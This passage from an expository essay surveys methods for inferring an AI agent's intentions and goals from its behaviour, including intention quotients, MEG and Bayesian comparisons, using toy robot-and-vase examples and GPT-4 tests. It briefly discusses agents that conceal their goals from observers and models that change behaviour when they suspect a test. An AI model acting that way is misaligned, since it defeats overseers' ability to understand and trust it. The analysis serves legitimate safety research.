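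| model has instructions to make the user say "banana" | user says "banana" | stops hinting at bananas | intended "banana" |
| same instructions | user says "apple" | none, continues to hint at bananas | did not intend "apple" |
| user wants a translation of French instructions for the explosive C-4 | user already knows how to make C-4 | refuses to translate | intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

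The last result is hard to believe, and Ward and colleagues present it as a warning. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence mentioned C-4, and so had misunderstood the situation. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless. In that case, they think the model may have intended to instruct the user.

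The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. An intervention in a causal model changes one variable and nothing else, but a language model learns about the intervention by reading text, which may affect it in other ways. A control prompt could have separated the two effects by having the user mention that the text is about C-4 but say that they do *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal would not depend on whether the outcome was guaranteed.

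*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as a general problem. People can reasonably guess at an animal's drives, such as hunger and fear, but they are often uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so the same behaviour fits several intentions. The paper suggests that models that act in an environment might be easier to interpret than models that only produce text.

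### Tests since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on later models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition but applies it to design, so that an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it. This shifts the focus from the agent's intentions to those of its builders, and the paper does not test whether the definition works for agents.

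Two other papers from 2026 give better evidence on whether the assumptions hold. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it reliably fetched the key and reached its goal. But a key also influenced it when there was no door to open. To test whether a useless key would attract the agent, one grid had two equally good routes with a key on one of them.

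An agent that reacts to useless objects sometimes changes its behaviour for reasons other than gaining utility, so the behavioural definition may attribute intentions to it that it doesn't have. Ward and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was approximately robustly optimal because it adapted to many kinds of task, but the agent in the grid world was good at its task and still reacted to the key.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental goals. Its method resembles fixing an outcome, since it compares matched versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as whether an action is useful or whether an honest way to complete the task is blocked. The tasks resemble ordinary work because a model told to play a role may only be following instructions. The banana demonstration is open to this objection. The paper also records when models mention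 that they might be in a test, since suspecting one can change their behaviour. An implausible guarantee in a prompt could easily make a model suspicious.

### What the causal test costs

The quotient requires an MDP and one policy. The utility-based definitions also require the agent's utility function, its beliefs, a causal model and a reference set. The courier and saboteur examples included this information, but it is much of what an investigator is trying to find out about a neural network trained on a mixture of rewards.

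The behavioural definition replaces the utility function with the agent's responses to interventions, but these may be just as hard to obtain. A trained policy is usually fixed and can respond only to changes it can detect. The robot could not detect that the vase will break with probability 0.8 on every route, because its model has no state for this. An investigator could instead put an already broken vase in the room. A saboteur that understood the situation would then go wide, since this is worth 10 and going near only 9. But if the robot had never encountered a broken vase during training, its reaction might not be evidence of its aim. Retraining the robot in the changed environment would let it adapt, but would test the training process as much as the robot that caused the damage.

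For a collision, the equivalent would be to make a car's software predict that the car will hit the pedestrian whatever it does. This seems possible only if the software plans with an explicit model of the street.

Ward and colleagues support their approach with a theorem by Richens and Everitt that the behaviour of a robustly optimal agent reveals its causal model of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the method, which mixes pairs of interventions in varying proportions to find the point at which the agent's best action changes. Each point gives an equation for one unknown probability. But the equations can be solved only if the agent's utility function is known, and the method assumes unlimited exact queries. The behavioural definition is meant for cases where the utility function is unknown, so the theorem offers it limited support. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*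 (2025) is more cautious and derives bounds on what an agent might decide, given that its behaviour follows some causal model.

An easier option, as with the cat that chases slow robots, is to look for situations where the two aims lead to different actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) mentions that the legal philosopher Duff proposed a *test of failure*. Roughly, a person intends a result if they would regard their action as a failure without it. If the vase survives a fast, close pass, the saboteur has failed but the courier hasn't.

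A policy can show this if the model lets the robot try again. Suppose a robot that has passed near the vase without breaking it can turn round and make another attempt, at the same cost as before. The saboteur turns round every time, since another attempt is worth 7, while the courier goes on to deliver its parcel. P_max is now 1 in both s0 and s1, because a robot that keeps trying eventually breaks the vase. If the vase breaks on the first pass, the courier's quotient over s0 and s1 is therefore 1.3 / 1.7, or about 0.765. This is the same as with the "ram" action and still counts as evidence of intentional behaviour. But in the state where the vase has survived a pass, the courier's quotient is 0 and the saboteur's is 1, with a scope of 1.

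Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow counterfactual traces that the agent would not produce, so an analyst can add one in which the robot turns round and breaks the vase on the second pass. If the analyst counts each state once, the courier's quotient falls to 1.3 / 2.7, or about 0.48, while the saboteur's remains 1. The verdict on the courier changes to "not enough evidence", and the analyst has not used either robot's utility function.

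## How strongly behaviour supports a claim about intention

Cano Córdoba describes the intention quotient as the amount of evidence that an agent aims at an event, and the scope of agency as the level of confidence in that assessment. In statistics, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes it more probable than rival hypotheses do. The quotient instead places the agent between the best and worst policies for reaching the event, neither of which is a rival explanation of why the agent acted as it did. An agent can also score highly by chance, because it has another goal, or because it is mistaken about the world.

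### Success by chance

Suppose an agent has ten actions, nine of which lead to the target set. If it picks an action at random, it reaches the set with probability 0.9. The best policy reaches it with probability 1 and the worst with probability 0, so the random agent has a quotient of 0.9 and a scope of 1, which counts as evidence of intentional behaviour. If only one of the ten actions led to the target set, the same agent would have a quotient of 0.1, which counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

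MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that takes the random agent as its zero point. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal instead of random choice. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, and the measure for a policy π is

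MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, and |D| is the number of actions available at each. The expectation E_π is over what the agent actually does. The candidate policies π′ represent agents that pursue U with varying competence. For each attainable expected utility, π′ is the highest-entropy (most random) policy that attains it.

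For a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility of the action), where β represents competence. When β is 0, the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the policy approaches the best one. When β is negative, the policy favours actions with low utility.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The model predicts this best when β is log 2, because it then gives the same probability of moving towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Under random choice it is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the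 cheese has an MEG of 0.69.

In the example with ten actions, where the utility is 1 for reaching the target set and 0 otherwise, this correction gives the random agent a score of 0 however many actions work. If nine work and the agent always takes the same one of them, the best model spreads its choice evenly over all nine, so the score is log(1/9) − log(1/10) = log(10/9), or about 0.11. If only one action works and the agent always takes it, the score is log 10, or about 2.30, although the intention quotient is 1 in both cases.

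If only one of the ten actions reaches the target, success is ten times as probable for an agent that pursues the target as for one that acts at random. If nine of the ten reach it, success is only 10/9 times as probable. It then takes 22 successes in a row to favour pursuit as strongly as a single success does when only one action works.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect of difficulty in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which wind sometimes blows an agent towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and calculated the best policy for each size. That policy's MEG for reaching the goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well. In another experiment, they made an agent choose suboptimal actions increasingly often, and its MEG fell towards 0.

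### What the correction leaves out

An agent that always avoids an outcome can get as high a MEG score as one that always pursues it, because a negative β predicts avoidance just as well as a positive one predicts pursuit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69. In the problem where nine of ten actions reach the target, an agent that always takes the tenth scores 2.30, far more than one that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They add that one could give the score a negative sign whenever the agent does worse than random. An investigator of a collision would need that sign. The quotient, by contrast, puts pursuit and avoidance at opposite ends of its scale.

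MEG is also almost unaffected by how much the agent's choice matters. Suppose a car on an icy road has two options, which lead to a collision with probability 0.970 and 0.972, and it always takes the second. A large enough β predicts this choice perfectly, so the car scores log 2, the same as the mouse that always gets its cheese. The score drops to 0 only if the two probabilities are equal. An analyst who replaced the quotient with MEG would therefore still need the scope of agency.

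Another limitation is that the score depends on which states the agent visits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first actions lead to different parts of the environment. The quotient lets the analyst evaluate both policies in the same states. Both measures require access to the environment or a model of it.

### Other comparisons with chance

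*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The proposed measure is the probability of the agent's policy under the second procedure divided by its probability under the first. If both procedures are equally likely beforehand, this ratio equals p / (1 − p) by Bayes' rule, where p is the probability that the policy came from the second procedure. A classifier trained on examples of both kinds can estimate p.

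To apply this ratio to the ten actions, suppose the rewards for reaching and missing the target are drawn at random, and optimal agents choose at random between equally good actions. Reaching the target is the better outcome half the time, so an optimal agent takes each of the nine successful actions with probability ½ · 1/9 = 1/18, compared with 1/10 for a random policy. The ratio is 5/9, so always reaching the target is slight evidence *against* having a goal, because an agent with a goal would be just as likely to want to miss. The tenth action, which misses, has a ratio of ½ / (1/10) = 5.

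Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on 10,000 small, randomly generated MDPs. The most useful feature for recognising optimal policies was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B, using training signals from either all the words in a text or only a few, and trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting models by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on a second dataset. This experiment relates to detecting goals only through an analogy between sparse training signals and sparse rewards. Their measure also concerns whether a policy serves some goal, whereas investigators need to know whether it serves a particular one.

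*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces the random agent with a stronger alternative, a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules apart from occasional deviations. An *agent* mostly chooses the best action for some goal. The paper gives both descriptions a prior probability of ½ and updates it with Bayes' rule. Its test system moves through a grid with four coloured balloons, which are the only possible goals. The device description takes only the square ahead and the last move as inputs.

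When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made the system's moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, the ratio was nearly 100,000. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it even by a poor route was strong evidence of a goal. This supports Cano Córdoba's assumption that one can recognise an aim in suboptimal behaviour, but for a different reason, since the ratio compares the agent description with an alternative explanation rather than the system's route with the best possible one.

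Orseau and colleagues' method gave a system that moved at random for 100 steps a 0.92 probability of being a device and a 0.08 probability of being an agent. The high probability is misleading because both descriptions fit badly. A third description, in which each of the four directions is equally likely at every step, would have made the moves about 20 times as probable as the device description did. The method assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device, so the result shows only which of the two fits better. The same limitation applies to a system that follows walls, which they classify as a device. Staying near walls was not among the four goals, so the comparison did not test whether the system had that goal.

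### Goals that predict the same behaviour

Ruling out chance leaves the question of which goal the agent has. By Bayes' rule, the odds of two goals G_1 and G_2 after observing behaviour b are

P(G_1 | b) / P(G_2 | b) = [P(b | G_1) / P(b | G_2)] · [P(G_1) / P(G_2)].

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second is the odds before the observation. If both goals make the behaviour equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. This happens with the courier and the saboteur, which both go near and fast but for different reasons.

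The observation may still make both goals more probable. Suppose that of 1,000 delivery robots, 899 are careful and always go wide, 100 are couriers that only want to save time, and one is a saboteur that wants to break the vase. A robot goes near and fast, which excludes the careful ones. The probability that it is the saboteur rises from 0.1% to 1/101, or about 1%. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of an intention to break the vase, in the sense that it makes that intention about ten times as probable. But the robot is still a hundred times as likely to be a courier, and a stricter threshold for the quotient would not change this, because its quotient is already 1, the highest possible.

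A different situation can distinguish the saboteur from the courier. In the room with the cat that chases slow robots, the saboteur goes slow past the vase and the courier goes fast. Suppose each does the opposite one time in twenty. Seeing the robot go slow there multiplies the odds that it is the saboteur by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the odds start at 1 to 100, two such observations raise them to 361 to 100, a probability of about 78%.

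Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the analyst favour counterfactual scenarios with a high scope of agency, but a scenario's scope does not indicate whether it can distinguish between rival goals. For example, the scope in the state beside the vase is 0.6 with or without the cat.

The evidence loop also combines scenarios differently from Bayes' rule. It averages their quotients, so a hundred scenarios with a quotient of 0.8 give the same result as one. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so many weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, while observations with a ratio of 1 add nothing, however many there are.

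An agent's goal is often ambiguous partway through its journey. In another of their tests, Orseau and colleagues follow a system that changes its destination. For part of its path, the calculation rules out the magenta balloon but does not distinguish between the other three, because the same corridor leads to all of them. The final destination becomes clear only after a later junction. An accident may interrupt an agent while its goal is still ambiguous.

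In the same test, the agent description fitted the path much worse than the device description when it assumed a single fixed goal. It fitted far better when Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at any step, with a probability that falls over time. The perfect-information definition of intention, by contrast, implies that an agent that gives up a goal never had it.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

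*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. Cano Córdoba suggests that such methods might help reconstruct the policy of an agent whose program is inaccessible. He also notes that some agents learn to conceal their goals, which could cause these methods to give wrong results.

Even without concealment, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward function, so the reward function is not *identifiable*. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each outcome leaves the best policy unchanged. If every outcome has the same reward, every policy is optimal. For any deterministic policy, one can also define a reward for doing exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues note that every measure of goal-directedness must exclude this last explanation, and they do so by letting the analyst define the goal over outcomes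 rather than actions.

An agent's behaviour can make its goal look narrower than it is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in CliffWorld, they also searched for the utility function that best explained each policy. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high even as the score for the true goal fell. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so those squares looked like the whole goal. An observer might likewise conclude that a car was aiming at one pedestrian when it would have hit any of them.

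All this assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites among earlier work. They treat a policy as the product of two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Several pairs can produce the same policy. For "near, fast", they include:

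| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| maximises the reward | for breaking the vase |
| maximises the reward | for saving time |
| minimises the reward | for keeping the vase intact |
| always goes near and fast, whatever the reward | any |

An observer cannot identify an agent's intention by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. A planner that minimises rewards is about as simple to describe as one that maximises them, and reversing the sign of every reward adds almost no complexity. A robot that wants to break a vase is therefore about as simple to describe as one that wants to protect it but systematically acts against that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

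MEG has the same ambiguity, since it gives the same score to a mouse that loves cheese and always approaches it as to one that hates cheese and always approaches it. The quotient avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that agents which intend an event come close to maximising its probability. For a machine, this assumption has some support beyond behaviour, because an investigator who knows that the robot's training rewarded success has good reason to dismiss the planner that minimises rewards. But knowing how the robot was trained does not rule out the second row of the table, since a courier is just as competent as a saboteur.

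### A robot with the wrong map

Suppose a robot wants to protect the vase, but its map wrongly marks going near and fast as perfectly safe. The map correctly gives the probability of breaking the vase as 0.2 for going near and slow and 0.1 for going wide. The robot goes near and fast, and its quotient for breaking the vase is 1. The robot is as likely as the saboteur to take this action, so Bayes' rule again leaves their relative odds unchanged. This time the ambiguity is between two combinations of goal and belief.

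An analyst who knows the robot's map can recalculate the quotient from it. On that map, the policy breaks the vase with probability 0 and no policy breaks it with probability above 0.2, so the quotient is 0 in both s0 and s1. The scope of 0.2 is too small for a verdict with the usual threshold of 0.5, but the evidence of intentional behaviour disappears. The calculation can also reveal a failed attempt. If a saboteur goes slow because its map wrongly shows this as the likeliest way to break the vase, its quotient is low in an accurate model but 1 in its own.

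An example from Ward and colleagues shows that replacing the probabilities may not be enough. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In an accurate model, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are the same event, so any calculation gives them the same score. In Louis's own model they are two events, and he wants only his uncle's death. An analyst who uses the agent's model must therefore adopt its states as well as its probabilities, and then decide which of those states correspond to the event under investigation.

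Ward and colleagues base their main definition of intention on the agent's own model, but acknowledge that the models inside real AI systems are difficult to examine. Some control programs explicitly predict the results of their actions, and an analyst could extract those predictions and give them to a model checker. Model-free agents may have no such predictions to extract. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition does not solve this problem, because it is equivalent to the main one only for robustly optimal agents, and a robot with a seriously wrong map is not robustly optimal.

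Cano Córdoba connects his approach to a philosophical debate over whether an agent's own reasoning is enough to explain its actions. Some philosophers think an interpreter must also bring in outside information through a *principle of charity*, roughly the assumption that the agent's beliefs are mostly true and its actions mostly sensible. Cano Córdoba shares this view, since his MDP serves as a model of what the agent knows. The assumption is reasonable when nothing more is known about the agent, but an accident is some reason to suspect the agent was mistaken.

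If the analyst relied only on the agent's own model, a car with no representation of pedestrians would have a scope of 0 for hitting them, and the analyst could never find evidence of intention. That may be the right answer about the car's aims, but its manufacturer should not benefit from leaving pedestrians out of the model. The analyst still needs an accurate model to calculate how dangerous the car was and what a better policy would have achieved.

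### Partial observability

An agent may have an accurate model and still not know which state it is in. Suppose a robot is in a corridor that divides into two branches, and a vase is equally likely to be in either. The robot will knock the vase over if it enters the same branch. A sensor identifies the vase's branch correctly with probability 0.8, and the robot always takes the branch the sensor does not indicate. This time the vase is on the left, the sensor wrongly indicates the right, and the robot turns left and breaks the vase.

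In an ordinary MDP, the state includes the vase's true position. Before the sensor reading, the robot's probability of breaking the vase is 0.2, the chance of a wrong reading. After a wrong reading, it is 1. Some policy breaks the vase for certain and another never does, so the scope is 1 in both states.

The robot's quotient remains 1 even if the comparison class is restricted to policies that use only the sensor. After the wrong reading, such a policy can still go left, which is certain to break the vase in the true state, or right, which is certain to avoid it. The analyst also has to replace the true state with the robot's *belief state*, the probability it should assign to each possible position given what it has observed.

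| | Before the reading | After the wrong reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotient in the true state | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| scope in the true state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| quotient in the belief state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scope in the belief state | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the reading, the robot should believe that the vase is on the right with probability 0.8. Turning left would break it with probability 0.2 and turning right with probability 0.8, so the robot chose the safest option by turning left. An analysis using the belief states finds evidence of non-intentional behaviour, while one using the true states does not find enough evidence for either verdict.

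This calculation requires the initial probabilities, the sensor's error rate, and everything the robot has observed so far. A model with belief states is also much harder to analyse, because it can have infinitely many of them. MEG already allows for limited observation, since it predicts each decision from what the agent observes, but MacDermott and colleagues provide algorithms only for the fully observable case.

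The belief states in the table are those of an ideal reasoner. A real robot might ignore the sensor's error rate or forget earlier readings. MacDermott and colleagues mention work by Biehl and Virgo on whether one can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about hidden facts. An analyst who finds such an interpretation could use the robot's actual beliefs. Without that interpretation, the calculation shows what the robot had reason to expect, which is closer to a test for negligence than for intention.

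### Intention as observable structure

These difficulties matter only if an intention is something behind the behaviour that an observer has to infer. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, propose an *externalist* account, which defines intentional action by observable patterns and makes no claims about mental states. They use information theory to express five features drawn from neuroscience. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable something is, and *mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another.

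| Feature | Measure | Value for intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| conflict | entropy of the next action, given current events | relatively high |
| cognitive control | log_2 [P(action given event) / P(action)] for each distracting event | negative for several events |
| memory | mutual information between past actions and the next one | high |
| endogeny | mutual information between any single event and the next action, given the previous action | close to 0 |
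| complexity | information about the next action that only a combination of events provides | high |

Cognitive control is the ability to stick to a goal despite distractions. For example, someone walking to work might usually keep going with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.3 if they notice a 20-dollar bill on the ground. If they notice one and keep going, the log ratio of these probabilities is log_2(0.3/0.9), or about −1.6. Endogeny means that the action comes from the agent and is not a reflex triggered by one event.

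Pandžić and colleagues treat intention as a matter of degree and say no single feature is enough to establish it. An agent that throws a die to choose its actions has high conflict, but normally no intention behind the choice. They expect the combination of features to exclude such cases. Random agents should score low on everything except conflict, while agents that plan with a model should score high on control, memory, endogeny and complexity.

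Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested these predictions, and one conflicts with their own definition of endogeny. They predict low endogeny for a random agent, but its actions are independent of every event, so the mutual information between its actions and any event is 0. Under their definition, a value of 0 indicates endogeny.

Agents with fixed policies raise a more serious problem. If an agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic memoryless policy, its next action is completely predictable from current events, so its level of conflict is 0. A saboteur robot that controls only its speed and goes fast past every vase always takes the same next action. The past therefore cannot make that action more predictable, no event makes it less likely, and no combination of events provides information about it. This robot shows fewer features of intentional action as it attacks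 vases more consistently.

The measures also cannot identify what an agent is aiming at. Suppose a robot faces north or south and a vase stands to the east or west, with all four combinations equally likely. A saboteur turns towards the vase, so it turns left if it faces north with the vase to the west, or south with the vase to the east. Its direction and the vase's position together determine the turn, but neither alone helps to predict it. This is the kind of complexity Pandžić and colleagues are looking for. But a careful robot that always turns away from the vase has the same five values, because swapping left and right does not change how much information the events carry. Pandžić and colleagues accept that their definitions are largely neutral about the content of goals. The account may help to decide whether a system acts intentionally, but someone investigating a collision needs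 to know whether the system was aiming at the pedestrian.

An externalist can still make that question meaningful by considering more of the agent's behaviour. The saboteur and the courier behave identically on the first pass, but only the saboteur turns round when the vase survives. The robot that believed going fast was safe takes the wide route once somebody corrects its map, whereas a saboteur with a correct map continues to go near and fast. These differences are as observable as the original action, and on Dennett's view they are why it is useful to attribute different goals and beliefs to the robots. But an investigator can discover them only by placing the robots in those situations or by working out from their programs what they would do there.
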